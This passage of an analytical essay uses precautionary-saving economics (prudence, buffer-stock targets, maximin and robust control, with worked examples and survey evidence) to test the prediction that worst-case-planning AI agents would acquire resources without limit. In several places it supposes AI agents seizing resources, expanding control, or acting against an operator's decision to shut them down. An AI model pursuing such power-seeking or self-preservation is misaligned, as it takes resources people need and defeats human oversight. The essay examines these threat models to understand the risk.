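# Precautionary saving as a guide to resource acquisition by uncertainty-averse AI agents

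## The prediction and the concepts behind it

Precautionary saving is the extra saving people do because their future is uncertain. It includes money a family puts aside in case someone loses a job, but not money put aside for a wedding next June. Economists have studied the motive since the 1960s and have a fairly exact account of when it arises, how strong it is and where it stops.

In AI safety the subject comes up because of a prediction about AI agents, that is, AI systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal. Some of these agents may plan cautiously, whether their developers intended it or not, and one might expect caution to make them harmless. On this prediction it does the reverse. In steps:

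1. People who are cautious about an uncertain future hold reserves against it.
2. An agent that plans for the worst case is more cautious still.
3. So a worst-case planner will hold larger reserves than a cautious person would.
4. For a capable AI agent there is always some worse case left to guard against, and more resources would help to guard against it.
5. So such an agent will go on gathering resources, perhaps without limit, and some of them will be resources that people need.

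Parts of this inference have already been published. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which favours training AI systems to avoid gambles with resources, discusses the concern that such systems might attempt a takeover to prevent catastrophes or make the long run less variable. It argues that modest payments for cooperation would usually outweigh both motives. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) draws the link more directly, arguing that power-seeking can come from "a drive to reduce uncertainty" and keep many actions available, even when there is no external reward for it.

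The steps from caution to acquisition use "cautious" in several senses, and economists have a separate term for each.

### Risk aversion is not enough

Economists use "risk" to mean uncertainty with known probabilities, as in a coin toss. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, for example 100 to a coin toss for 50 or 150. The standard theory represents such a person by a utility function u, which assigns a number to each level of consumption, and assumes that the person maximises average (or "expected") utility. Risk aversion then means that the curve of u flattens as consumption grows, so marginal utility (u′), the value of one extra unit of consumption, is lower for the rich than for the poor.

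Precautionary saving requires a further condition, which Hayne Leland described in 1968 and Agnar Sandmo in 1970. Marginal utility must be convex, falling steeply at first and then more and more gently, which means that the third derivative of u must be positive. Miles Kimball named this property prudence and showed how to measure it in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (1989).

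A small example makes the difference visible. A household earns 100 now and will earn an amount y in the next period, after which the story ends. It can save an amount s at no interest, and it cares equally about the two periods. Its utility is the natural logarithm of consumption, so marginal utility is one divided by consumption. The household picks s to maximise

ln(100 − s) + E[ln(y + s)],

where E stands for the average over the possible incomes. At the best choice, the last unit saved is worth as much tomorrow, on average, as it costs today:

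1/(100 − s) = E[1/(y + s)].

This first-order condition is a special case of the one in Kimball's two-period model, which sets marginal utility today equal to expected marginal utility tomorrow.

If next period's income is surely 100, the condition holds at s = 0 and the household saves nothing. Now let income be 50 or 150 with equal chance. The average is still 100. With no saving, a unit today is worth 1/100, or 0.0100, while a unit tomorrow is worth on average ½(1/50 + 1/150), or 0.0133. That is a third more, because the bad outcome raises the value of an extra unit by more than the good outcome lowers it. So the household shifts consumption forward until

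1/(100 − s) = ½[1/(50 + s) + 1/(150 + s)],

which simplifies to s² + 100s = 1250 and gives s ≈ 11.2. It consumes 88.8 now, and then either 61.2 or 161.2.

Compare a household with the quadratic utility function u(c) = c − c²/600, which rises over every amount in the example. This household is risk-averse as well: in the second period, a sure 93.8 would be as good to it as the coin toss between 50 and 150. Its marginal utility, however, is 1 − c/300, a straight line, and the average of a straight line depends only on average income. The first-order condition is therefore

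1 − (100 − s)/300 = 1 − (100 + s)/300

whether next period's income is certain or not, and the answer is s = 0 in both cases. The household dislikes the risk and does no precautionary saving at all. So the first step of the prediction is false if "cautious" means only "risk-averse". It needs prudence.

For a prudent saver the result is quite general. As *A Characterization of the n-th Degree Bounded Stochastic Dominance* (2022) restates it, such a saver puts more aside whenever future labour income becomes riskier in a standard technical sense, roughly that every risk-averse person would dislike the change. Kimball's contribution was to say how much more. Economists already measured risk aversion by the ratio −u″/u′. He measured prudence by the ratio one derivative further along, −u‴/u″, and found that a small risk affects the saver roughly as a sure loss would, the loss being prudence times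 half the variance of the risk. For log utility, prudence is 2 divided by consumption. The household in the example will consume 111.2 on average next period, and half the variance of its income is 1250, so the equivalent loss is (2/111.2) × 1250, or about 22.5. It behaves as if its total resources were 22.5 smaller, and since it splits them evenly between the periods, half of the loss, 11.2, comes out of consumption today. (For this particular gamble the approximation happens to be exact.)

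The household stops at 11.2 because saving requires it to consume less today. As it cuts back, a unit of consumption today becomes more valuable, and as the reserve grows, a unit tomorrow becomes less valuable. At 11.2 the two are equal. If an agent gives up nothing when it sets resources aside, the left-hand side of the condition drops out. The right-hand side shrinks as the reserve grows but never reaches zero, so the agent never has enough. The absence of this tradeoff contributes at least as much as prudence does to an unlimited appetite for resources.

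The household in the example can also deal with its risk only by saving. If it could swap the coin toss for a sure 100, its saving would go back to zero. Economists therefore look for the precautionary motive where insurance is missing. For instance, Muraviev and Wüthrich (2012), in *Exponential Utility with Non-Negative Consumption*, confirm for a fairly general class of incomplete markets that uninsurable future income makes an investor consume less in the present.

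Kimball describes prudence as the propensity to prepare for uncertainty, and risk aversion as how far one would "turn away from uncertainty if one could". The quadratic household saves nothing, yet it would accept up to 6.2 less next period if that made its income certain. So an AI agent with no motive to hoard may still have a motive to try to remove the source of the risk.

### When the odds are unknown

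Both households know the odds they face. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The usual illustration has two urns, each with 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person names a colour and wins a prize by drawing a ball of that colour. Many people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix, although they have no reason to think either colour is rarer in the other urn. This preference for known probabilities is ambiguity aversion, which some writers call uncertainty aversion.

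The strictest decision rule in common use for an agent with this attitude is maximin. The agent judges each option by its worst case across all the models it considers possible, then chooses the option whose worst case is best. A model here assigns probabilities to everything that may happen, and the uncertainty set is the collection of models the agent guards against.

A maximin planner's caution depends almost entirely on that set of models. Suppose a farmer uses maximin in both of the following cases and cares only about average earnings. She can plant a hardy crop that earns 80 in a dry year and 120 in a wet one, or a delicate crop that earns 30 in a dry year and 300 in a wet one. If she allows for every probability of a wet year from zero to one, the worst model for either crop is a certain dry year, so she plants the hardy one. If good records let her narrow that probability to between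 40% and 60%, the worst model for either crop has a 40% chance of a wet year. Under that model the delicate crop averages 138 and the hardy crop 96, so she plants the delicate one.

The same holds for saving. In the two-period example, a maximin planner whose uncertainty set contains only the fair coin toss saves 11.2, the same as the ordinary household. If the set also includes a model in which income is certain to be 50, the planner saves 25. Worst-case planners are therefore more cautious than prudent people when their uncertainty sets are wide, but little or no more cautious when the sets are narrow. Anyone who makes the prediction about a particular AI agent should explain where that agent's uncertainty set comes from.

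Robust control is similar to maximin but less extreme. The planner acts as if an opponent chose the worst model for the planner, but the opponent must either stay within a set distance of the planner's best guess or face a penalty that grows with that distance. Because this rules out or heavily penalizes large distortions of the odds, unlikely disasters do not automatically determine the plan.

### Resources as an instrumental goal

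The literature on the claim that AI agents will gather resources mostly does not rely on uncertainty aversion. Its central concept is the instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps achieve something else, whereas a final goal is pursued for its own sake. Acquiring resources is supposed to be instrumental for a very wide range of final goals.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources, meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. His standard example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, and nothing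 in its utility function counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes ways of getting what others own that range from trade, through manipulation and theft, to murder. The robot in this argument maximises expected utility and gives no extra weight to the worst case.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim instrumental convergence, and his discussion of resources comes closest to the economics of saving. He noted that an agent could use extra resources to build backup systems and perimeter defences. With mature technology, the cost of acquiring more would keep falling, so the build-up of safeguards "might well continue indefinitely" even with steeply declining returns. In the terms of the two-period example, the benefit of another unit falls, but its cost falls too, so the benefit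 may always exceed the cost. Bostrom also recognised limits to the argument, since expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks a low-cost way to acquire resources, or for one whose competitors have already secured those available.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the mathematical core of the idea as an inequality. If an agent gets additional options at no cost, and all its old options remain open and keep their value, then the best expected result it can attain does not go down, though it may not go up either. Acquiring resources in practice also takes time, changes the environment and provokes responses, and each of these can make having more resources worse than having fewer.

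Philosophers disagree about how much prediction this supports. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences do not establish a claim strong enough for the conclusion that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He counts resources as a form of power and finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most final goals, but he proves that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals. He thinks the ranking is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so his results do not automatically apply to a maximin planner. Neither do the narrower power-seeking theorems from reinforcement learning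 that he sets out to generalise.

### A reserve or control

Even if a worst-case planner does accumulate resources, the effect on everyone else depends greatly on which resources it accumulates. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish between having robust plans and controlling resources that humanity depends on, both of which people call power. For example, someone taking a bus to the airport has a more robust plan if they have money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down. Levinstein and Rushing consider it predictable that an AI agent with goals would seek robustness, but much less clear that it would seek control of resources, since that depends on its goals, its abilities and what it starts with. They still put the chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity at about 25%.

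The taxi money and the 11.2 units in the two-period example are both hedges. They soften a bad outcome without changing other people's control over the world. Control expansion means reducing uncertainty by gaining power over its source, including other people's resources or decisions, as a traveller would by commandeering the bus.

Whether a cautious agent responds with a hedge or with control expansion, and how far it goes, depends on its circumstances. Five questions help identify the relevant ones. These questions apply to a household or a central bank as much as to an AI agent.

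1. What caps accumulation? In the two-period example the cap is the consumption that the household gives up. Over a longer life it may be impatience, a preference for consuming sooner that is strong enough to pull wealth down when there is no risk. Prudence and impatience together can produce a buffer stock, a reserve with a target size, which its owner rebuilds when it is low and spends when it is high. An agent that consumes nothing needs a cap from somewhere else.
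2. Can the agent afford the reserve, or obtain it at all? Poor households may be very prudent and own very little.
3. How long is the horizon? The household in the example has one future period to protect. An agent whose goal lies decades away has more to guard against, and more time for an early acquisition to pay off.
4. Can the agent trust the reserve? Savings in a bank that fails in the same crisis that takes away the job are no use in the worst case, and a worst-case planner may then hold less of them, or look for some other protection.
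5. Does safety require control over others? Against a bad harvest, stored grain will do. But if the danger is another party's decision, such as an operator's decision to switch a system off, a larger stock of grain or money may do nothing to remove it. Levinstein and Rushing accordingly expect more aggressive measures from an AI system that sees people as a genuine threat to its survival.

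## A household that saves toward a target

The household in the two-period example had one uncertain year ahead of it, but most households face another every year. In the early 1990s the economists Angus Deaton and Christopher Carroll explained why a household that is both prudent and impatient builds its reserve up to a certain size relative to its income and then stops, rather than adding to it every year for life.

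Risk gives an impatient household a reason to save, but that reason weakens as its wealth grows. When the household has ample savings, a bad year hardly affects what it can consume, so its impatience outweighs its prudence and it spends down its wealth. As wealth falls, the same bad year would force a deeper cut in consumption, so each extra unit of savings becomes more valuable. The household's target buffer stock is the level of wealth at which the two motives balance.

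Deaton's household cannot borrow because nobody will lend to it. Carroll's household could borrow, but each year it has a small chance of earning nothing, and if that happened while it was in debt, it would have nothing to consume. No other gain could make up for that, so it always keeps some savings. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, prove that Carroll's household behaves more and more like Deaton's as the chance of zero income shrinks.

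### Computing a target

Most buffer-stock models need a computer to solve. Carroll and Toche (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving*, made the risk so stark that the target has a formula. Their worker has the same chance p of losing the job every year. Anyone who loses it never works again and lives on savings from then on. With logarithmic utility, the target is approximately

m ≈ 1 + 1 / [(γ − r) + δ(1 + (γ + δ − r)/p)].

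Here m is the household's resources, meaning its savings plus this year's income, measured in years of income. The symbol γ is the growth rate of income for someone who stays employed, r is the interest rate, and δ is the rate at which the household discounts the future.

Suppose income grows by 2% a year, the interest rate is 3%, the household discounts the future at 4%, and the chance of losing the job is 1%. Then (γ + δ − r)/p is 0.03/0.01, or 3, and the expression in square brackets is −0.01 + 0.04 × 4, or 0.15. The target is therefore about 7.7 years of income. The exact formula gives 7.4 years, made up of one year of current income and 6.4 years of savings.

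At that target the worker consumes slightly more than a year's income, 1.06, because the savings earn interest. After a job loss, the same person would consume 4% of the remaining wealth each year, which starts at about 0.26. Carroll and Toche show that at the target, approximately,

p × (1.06 − 0.26)/0.26 ≈ γ + δ − r.

The left side measures the precautionary motive. It is the chance of job loss times the resulting fall in consumption, divided by consumption after the fall, and comes to about 0.03. The right side measures impatience and is also 0.03. Suppose the worker had only half the savings but kept spending the same amount. Consumption after a job loss would start at 0.13, and the left side would be about 0.07, more than double the right. The worker would do better to spend less and rebuild the savings. The right side does not depend on wealth, so impatience is equally strong at every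 level of savings, while the precautionary motive weakens as savings grow.

The target depends on both the risk of job loss and how heavily the household discounts the future. If the chance of job loss doubles to 2% and income growth stays the same, the target rises from 7.7 to 12.1. If instead the household discounts the future at 8%, the target falls to 2.6. As the chance of job loss goes to zero, the target goes to 1, which means the household holds no savings.

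These targets are large because the disaster is permanent, and they are far smaller with more ordinary risks. In *A Direct Test of the Buffer-Stock Model of Saving*, Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri (2007) simulated a thousand households whose incomes vary from year to year and have a 0.5% chance of falling to zero. The targets ranged from about 1.2 years of income for the least patient households to 1.45 for the most patient. These figures include the current year's income, and without it the reserve is worth about two and a half to five and a half months' pay.

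Access to credit or insurance lowers the target further. *Dissecting Saving Dynamics* (Carroll, Slacalek and Sommer, 2019) adds unemployment benefits to the model. A worker who knows some income will arrive after a job loss needs less in reserve and may even be willing to borrow. Fitted to American data, the model tracks most of the movement in the national saving rate from the 1960s on. In the model, easier credit accounts for the long decline in saving before 2007. Falling household wealth was the largest factor in the sharp rise during the recession that followed, and fear of unemployment was the second largest.

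In all of these models, the household cannot change its chance of job loss, so its reserve can only be a hedge against that risk. The theory gives no evidence on whether a household that could eliminate the risk would be content with a reserve.

### When patience removes the target

A household saves toward a target only if it is impatient enough, and Carroll and Shanker set out how impatient it must be. The household in their model has the utility function c^(1−g)/(1−g), where g measures risk aversion. R is the return factor, so an interest rate of 3% means R = 1.03. B is the discount factor, the weight the household puts on next year's utility relative to this year's. G is the growth factor of income.

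Suppose first that there is no risk and the household can borrow freely. With interest and discounting added, the first-order condition of the two-period example makes c^(−g) this year equal to RB times c^(−g) next year, so consumption grows each year by the factor (RB)^(1/g). Two comparisons then matter:

- Growth impatience: (RB)^(1/g)/G is below 1.
- Return impatience: (RB)^(1/g)/R is below 1.

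A growth-impatient household wants its consumption to grow more slowly than its income. Once its wealth is large relative to income, it prefers to let that ratio fall. A return-impatient household wants its consumption to grow more slowly than money left in the bank. A household that isn't return-impatient couldn't afford its preferred path, because consuming even a tiny amount today would commit it to future consumption with an infinite total cost.

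The table compares four households that differ only in B. All have R = 1.03, g = 2 and G = 1 (no income growth). The last two columns assume no risk and show the share of lifetime wealth (savings plus the present value of all future income) that each household spends in the first year if it plans for 50 years or for 500.

| B | Preferred growth of consumption | (RB)^(1/g)/G | (RB)^(1/g)/R | Spent in year 1 of 50 | Spent in year 1 of 500 |
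|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | −0.6% a year | 0.994 | 0.965 | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.98 | +0.5% a year | 1.005 | 0.975 | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 1.00 | +1.5% a year | 1.015 | 0.985 | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 1.04 | +3.5% a year | 1.035 | 1.005 | 1.8% | 0.05% |

At B = 0.96 both conditions hold, and the household has a target if its income is uncertain. At B = 1.00 the household gives every future year the same weight as the present one, and the growth impatience condition fails. With a very long horizon, it spends about 1.5% of its wealth a year while that wealth earns 3%. Its wealth therefore keeps growing while its income doesn't, so the ratio of wealth to income may never settle.

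The household with B = 1.04 cares more about next year than about this one. It wants its consumption to grow by 3.5% a year, which is faster than its savings grow, so return impatience fails as well. The further ahead it plans, the less it spends now, and its current spending goes to zero as the horizon goes to infinity. It hoards more completely than any precautionary saver in the literature, even though it faces no uncertainty.

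For B = 1.00 and B = 1.04, these results apply only in a world without risk. Carroll and Shanker's proof that an optimal plan exists under uncertainty also requires that consuming one's income forever have a finite total value. With constant income, that means B must be below 1. The household with B = 0.98 meets this requirement, so it has a well-defined plan under uncertainty, but it is still too patient for growth impatience. With these numbers, growth impatience requires B to be below 1/1.03, or about 0.971, the point at which the household discounts the future at exactly the rate of interest.

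Chamberlain and Wilson (2000) consider a consumer who lives forever with uncertain income and possibly uncertain interest rates. They prove that if these are random enough, and the long-run average interest rate is at least as high as the discount rate, then consumption eventually grows without bound with probability one. Wealth must also grow without bound to pay for it.

The reasoning is easiest to follow on the line itself, with a constant interest rate. Marginal utility is never negative, and under the best plan it is on average no higher next year than today, so it must eventually settle at some level. That level cannot be positive, because consumption would then have to stay constant while income shocks kept changing what the consumer could afford. Marginal utility therefore goes to zero, and for a consumer who always wants more, that happens only as consumption goes to infinity.

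In this borderline case, wealth grows only because of uncertainty. Without it, the same consumer would hold wealth and consumption steady forever. A more patient consumer's wealth would grow endlessly even without uncertainty. Carroll and Shanker also point out that precautionary saving against income risk becomes negligible as wealth becomes very large, because income then pays for only a tiny part of consumption. A household in this model that is already rich and keeps accumulating therefore does so because it is patient rather than because it fears a bad year.

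When some changes in income are permanent, an individual household has a target only if it meets a slightly stricter form of growth impatience. In one of Carroll and Shanker's examples, quadrupling the variance of permanent shocks eliminates the individual target. They warn against attributing this to precaution, because the target is a ratio of wealth to income, and a permanent fall in income raises that ratio even if the household doesn't save more. The population as a whole still has a stable ratio, because households whose incomes have fallen count for less in the total.

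### Forty years of work and then retirement

Chamberlain and Wilson model a consumer who lives forever. An actual household has perhaps forty years of work and twenty of retirement, and its reasons to save change over that time. In *Consumption Over the Life Cycle*, Gourinchas and Parker (2002) fitted a model with uncertain earnings to average income and consumption at each age. They found that young households behave as buffer-stock savers. Around age 40, the typical household starts saving for retirement and behaves more like one that knows its future income.

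The age at which buffer-stock saving ends is uncertain. Carroll (2011), in an earlier paper also called *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, says that this phase lasts from age 25 to about 40 or 45 in Gourinchas and Parker's estimates. He adds that Marco Cagetti, using the same model with different data, found the median household behaving this way into its 50s.

Gourinchas and Parker attribute the switch mostly to the path of expected income, and growth impatience helps to explain why. The household with B = 0.98 wants its consumption to grow by 0.5% a year. While it is young and expects its income to grow by 2% a year, its growth-impatience ratio is 1.005/1.02, or 0.985, and it has a target. When its income stops growing, the ratio rises to 1.005 and it no longer has a target. Its tastes and the risks it faces haven't changed, but it now expects its income to be no higher in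 the future, and much lower after retirement, so it saves for that.

Retirement savings then serve much of the buffer's purpose. Gourinchas and Parker note that older households already hold significant wealth for retirement, which also protects their consumption when income changes. A separate emergency fund adds less for someone with a large pension pot, at least if they can access the money.

Death also limits accumulation in a cruder way. A household that expects to die has a finite number of years to provide for, however patient it is. Even if no individual ever stopped accumulating, deaths could limit the population's total wealth. Carroll and Shanker work out the condition for an economy in which the estates of the dead vanish. If 99% of households survive each year, the growth-impatience ratio need only be below 1 after it is multiplied by 0.99. For B = 0.98 and no income growth,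 the product is 0.995, so total wealth does not outgrow total income. This limit would be weaker if heirs inherited the wealth and kept saving.

### What households own and what they say they need

Economists have disagreed about how much household wealth is precautionary. *Disentangling the Importance of the Precautionary Saving Motive* (Kennickell and Lusardi, 2004) reviews earlier estimates that range from nothing detectable to half the wealth of the median household. Studies usually test whether people with riskier incomes have more wealth, after controlling for factors such as age and education.

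Business owners can badly distort that comparison. Their incomes are volatile, and they own a lot of wealth that has nothing to do with precaution, such as the business itself. If a researcher pools them with employees, wealth will rise with risk even if nobody is saving against risk. *Precautionary Savings and the Importance of Business Owners* (Hurst, Kennickell and colleagues, 2005) therefore examined the two groups separately, using an American survey that followed families through the 1980s and 1990s. Precautionary savings against labour-income risk came to less than 10% of total household wealth in each group, but pooling the groups produced a misleadingly high figure. A second survey confirmed that the share was below 10%.

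In the 1995 and 1998 Surveys of Consumer Finances, American households reported how much they thought they needed "in savings for unanticipated emergencies" and other unexpected things. Kennickell and Lusardi used these answers to avoid the problem of measuring risk. These amounts added up to 8% of total net worth, or about 20% of financial wealth. The median household wanted a reserve equal to 14% of its normal annual income, or roughly seven weeks' worth. The mean was 64%, because a minority wanted very large reserves.

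Age made more difference than owning a business. The median answer was 10% of income among working-age employees, 16% among business owners, and 35% among people aged 62 or over without a business. Older people may be thinking of health costs as well as income. The distribution of answers in inflation-adjusted dollars hardly changed between 1995 and 1998, although booming share and house prices had made households much richer. We would expect this if people have a fairly fixed idea of how much they need.

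However, 48% of the working-age employees had financial assets worth less than the reserve they said they needed, and 17% still fell short when homes, retirement accounts and other property were included. Kennickell and Lusardi therefore think 8% may be an upper bound on the precautionary wealth people actually hold. Respondents may also have named a sum without considering whether they could afford it, or thought only of small emergencies like a broken boiler, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

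A recent European estimate is similar. Horioka and Ventura (2025), in *An Innovative Method for Imputing Household Saving for Individual Motives*, used a 2017 survey of 20 countries in which savers named their reasons for saving. Precaution was the most common, at 62.5%. To estimate how much money each motive accounts for, they combined how often it was named with the extra wealth, relative to income, of the people who named it. On this measure, precaution accounts for 7.9% of financial net worth and retirement for 50.3%.

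The 7.9% estimate is less reliable than its agreement with the American figure suggests. The estimated effect of the precautionary motive on wealth was not statistically significant, and the sample includes only households that had saved something in the past year, which leaves out many households with the smallest reserves. The motive's estimated share of newly accumulated financial assets is much larger, at 30.4%. Horioka and Ventura attribute the gap to the short horizon of precautionary saving. A household needs its emergency reserve soon, so it saves more per year toward a given sum than it would for retirement. They also find that precaution accounts for a much smaller share of wealth in countries with generous public health systems.

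None of this establishes that households save toward a target, and the most direct test suggests that many do not. Jappelli and colleagues used Italian surveys from 2002 and 2004 that asked about emergency savings much as the American survey did. The median answer was 25,000 euros, slightly more than a year's income for the households under 50 that they studied. If the buffer-stock model is right, households should spend freely when their resources exceed their target and hold back when they fall short. In simulations, each extra euro above the target goes with 0.62 euros of extra consumption (0.4 to 0.8 across plausible versions of the model), compared with 0.012 euros in the Italian data.

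Jappelli and colleagues looked for groups in which the model might do better, including the self-employed, single-earner households and people who gave impatient answers to a question about waiting for lottery winnings. The model failed in all of them. Errors in the data could explain this result only if they accounted for more than 95% of the variation in measured resources, which is not credible for this survey. They conclude that young Italians are less impatient, relative to their prudence, than buffer-stock models assume.

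The result can be read more leniently, because the survey question concerned only emergencies. A 35-year-old couple who want 25,000 euros for emergencies and own 60,000 may have set aside the rest for old age, and so have no reason to spend it. The test is therefore strong evidence against the view that a single target governs all of a young household's wealth, but weaker evidence against the view that people keep a modest emergency reserve within a larger stock of savings, which the American and European figures also suggest.

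### Why the reserve stays small

In the buffer-stock model, the size of the reserve depends on more than uncertainty. More severe temporary income shocks raise the target of the household with B = 0.96, but it still has a target however severe they become, because growth impatience does not depend on their severity. If the shocks return to their original level and B rises above 0.971, the household no longer has a target, even though it faces no more risk than it did at the start.

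So the reserve stays small mostly because of the household's own traits and circumstances. The household prefers to consume sooner rather than later. While it is young, it expects to earn more later, which makes saving less attractive. It can often borrow, claim benefits or turn to relatives, so it needs less savings. Its needs also eventually end. Of these factors, the preference for consuming sooner does the most to limit how much a long-lived saver accumulates. That preference presupposes a desire to consume, which an AI system with some other kind of goal may not have.

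## A household that distrusts its own forecasts

In the models so far, households know the odds they face. Carroll and Toche's worker, for example, knows that the chance of losing the job each year is 1%. An actual worker can't look this up, and someone who plans for the worst plausible figure will save a different amount from someone who plans for the most likely one. Whether the first person saves more or less than the second depends on what they are unsure about.

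### Doubt about income

Take again the household that earns 100 now and either 50 or 150 next period. When the odds were known to be even, it saved 11.2 with log utility and nothing with quadratic utility. Suppose now that it has no idea of the odds. It regards every chance of the low income, from zero to one, as possible, and it applies maximin. However much it saves, it would rather earn 150 than 50, so its worst model is always the one in which income is certain to be 50. With log utility it therefore maximises

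ln(100 − s) + ln(50 + s),

which gives s = 25, the figure mentioned earlier. It consumes 75 now, and 75 again if the low income arrives. All of the 25 is precautionary saving, because the household would save nothing if it knew that its income would be 100.

The quadratic household also saves 25. In its worst case, income is lower but certain, and any household whose marginal utility falls as it consumes more will spread a known total of 150 evenly over two periods. A maximin planner therefore does not need prudence to save. The first step of the prediction failed for this household when it knew its odds, because it was risk-averse but not prudent, but the step holds when the odds are unknown and the household plans for the worst.

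When doubt is milder, both motives affect saving. The table shows how much each household saves if it considers every probability of the low income from 50% up to a given maximum.

| Highest chance of the low income considered | Log household saves | Quadratic household saves |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 14.6 | 5 |
| 75% | 19.0 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 |

The quadratic household saves half of the fall in average income under its worst model. The log household saves that amount plus an extra amount for the remaining risk. This extra saving shrinks to zero as the low income becomes certain.

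The reserve is limited even under maximin. If the household thought its income might be zero, it would save 50 of its 100 and consume the rest today. A longer horizon would increase saving more. A household that allowed for nine further periods without income would save 90, and the share saved would approach 100% as the number of periods grew.

Many economists find maximin too extreme. A common alternative is the smooth ambiguity model, in which people assign a probability to each model and then give bad models extra weight. Peter (2019), in *Revisiting precautionary saving under ambiguity*, finds that both ambiguity and a stronger aversion to it raise saving in a two-period problem of this kind. Kajii and Xue, in *Precautionary Saving with Changing Income Ambiguity*, show that more ambiguity means more saving, but only under an assumption about how the possible income risks relate to one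 another. Suen (2022), in *Precautionary Saving Behaviour under Ambiguity*, derives three sets of sufficient conditions, which involve people's willingness to shift consumption over time as well as their attitudes to risk and ambiguity. *Precautionary Saving and Ambiguity* gives some conditions under which ambiguity aversion increases precautionary saving and others under which it reduces it. The clean result in the table therefore depends largely on maximin.

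### Doubt about the savings

So far, a unit put aside has always been worth a unit later. Suppose instead that in the worst case the household gets back only R for each unit it saves, so that R = 0.75 means losing a quarter. If this loss can coincide with the low income, the log household maximises

ln(100 − s) + ln(50 + Rs),

and the answer is

s = 50 − 25/R.

The household saves because it doubts its future income, but it saves less when it also doubts that its savings will hold their value. It saves 25 when R = 1, about 16.7 when R = 0.75, and nothing when R is 0.5 or less. At R = 0.5, it consumes 100 today and may have only 50 to consume tomorrow. An extra unit would be worth twice as much to it tomorrow as today, but it would have to give up two units today to be sure of having one tomorrow.

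This result depends on the bank failing in a year when income is low. If the bank could fail only in a year when the household earned 150, the household would keep saving 25, because its worst case would still be a low income with its savings intact.

The household's worst-case income of 50 also matters. If that income were zero, a household with log utility would save 50 for any R above zero. A more risk-averse household, with g = 2 in the utility function of the previous section, would save 50 when R = 1 and about 59 when R = 0.5. An unreliable reserve returns less for each unit saved, which is a reason to save less, but it also leaves the household poorer later, which is a reason to save more. With g = 2 and no other income, the second reason is stronger. So a worst-case planner that depends entirely on its reserve may respond to doubts about the reserve by making it bigger.

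### Planning against an imaginary opponent

*Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) uses robust control instead of maximin. The consumer in its model has a best guess about how income behaves but suspects that the guess is somewhat wrong. Economists have since applied robust control to other problems, including the size of Korea's foreign-currency reserves.

They started from the permanent-income model, in which people consume what their lifetime resources can sustain. The consumer has quadratic utility, lives indefinitely, and can borrow and lend at an interest rate equal to the rate at which they discount the future. As Luo and Young (2013), in *Consumption, Market Price of Risk, and Wealth Accumulation under Induced Uncertainty*, remind their readers, known risk has no effect on consumption in this model, for the same reason that it had none on the quadratic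 household. Hansen and his co-authors then added distrust, in four steps:

1. The consumer's best guess is that income shocks follow a bell curve with an average of zero.
2. An imaginary, malevolent opponent may move the average of the next shock by an amount v. The spread stays the same.
3. The opponent pays a penalty of θv². A large θ makes distortions expensive and represents a consumer who mostly trusts the best guess. A small θ represents a distrustful one.
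4. The consumer chooses the plan that does best after the opponent has done its worst.

QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, an online lecture on the paper, explains that the penalty is proportional to relative entropy, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Distributions that differ little are hard to tell apart with limited data, so the opponent incurs a small penalty for errors that the consumer would be slow to notice and a large one for obvious errors.

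The quadratic household shows the mechanism on a small scale. Let its income next period follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. The opponent can lower the average by d at a penalty of kd². Since the household evens out its consumption, it saves half of whatever the opponent takes, so s = d/2. The opponent goes on lowering the average until the harm from one more unit equals the extra penalty:

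1 − (100 − d + s)/300 = 2kd.

If k = 0.0175, the solution is d = 20 and s = 10. Doubling the penalty roughly halves both numbers. The household now saves even with quadratic utility, because the opponent lowers its average income.

Over many periods, the opponent can also choose when the harm comes. A brief dip in income does little damage because the consumer can cover it from savings, but a lasting fall forces the consumer to consume less. QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* illustrates this with a consumer whose income is subject to permanent shocks and to temporary shocks twice as large. Consumption changes by the full amount of a permanent shock but by only 5% of a temporary one, so permanent shocks account for 99% of the variance of changes in consumption.

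In the worst-case income process, therefore, bad news leads to more bad news. Under the best guess, a shock that makes the consumer poorer raises marginal utility, which is then expected to stay at its new level. In the worst case, the effect keeps growing. For one moderately distrustful consumer in the lecture, it grows by about 3% a period and is 84% larger after twenty periods. The consumer plans for this worst case and so saves more, without having to believe it will happen. In the words of QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty*, the decision maker "deliberately tilts against himself" to find a plan that will hold up if the best guess is wrong.

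Hansen and colleagues showed that this distrust cannot be detected from consumption and saving data alone, because a distrustful consumer makes the same choices as a more patient one who trusts the forecasts. This equivalence is a reason to doubt that worst-case planners will stop at a target, since patience removed the target in ordinary buffer-stock models. When a trusting consumer would expect level consumption, a distrustful one in the same position plans for consumption to rise and needs growing wealth to pay for it.

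With quadratic utility, though, the rise ends. Marginal utility reaches zero at a finite level of consumption (300 for the household in the example), and someone who can afford that level indefinitely has no use for more. A consumer with log utility has no such ceiling.

### How much distrust is reasonable

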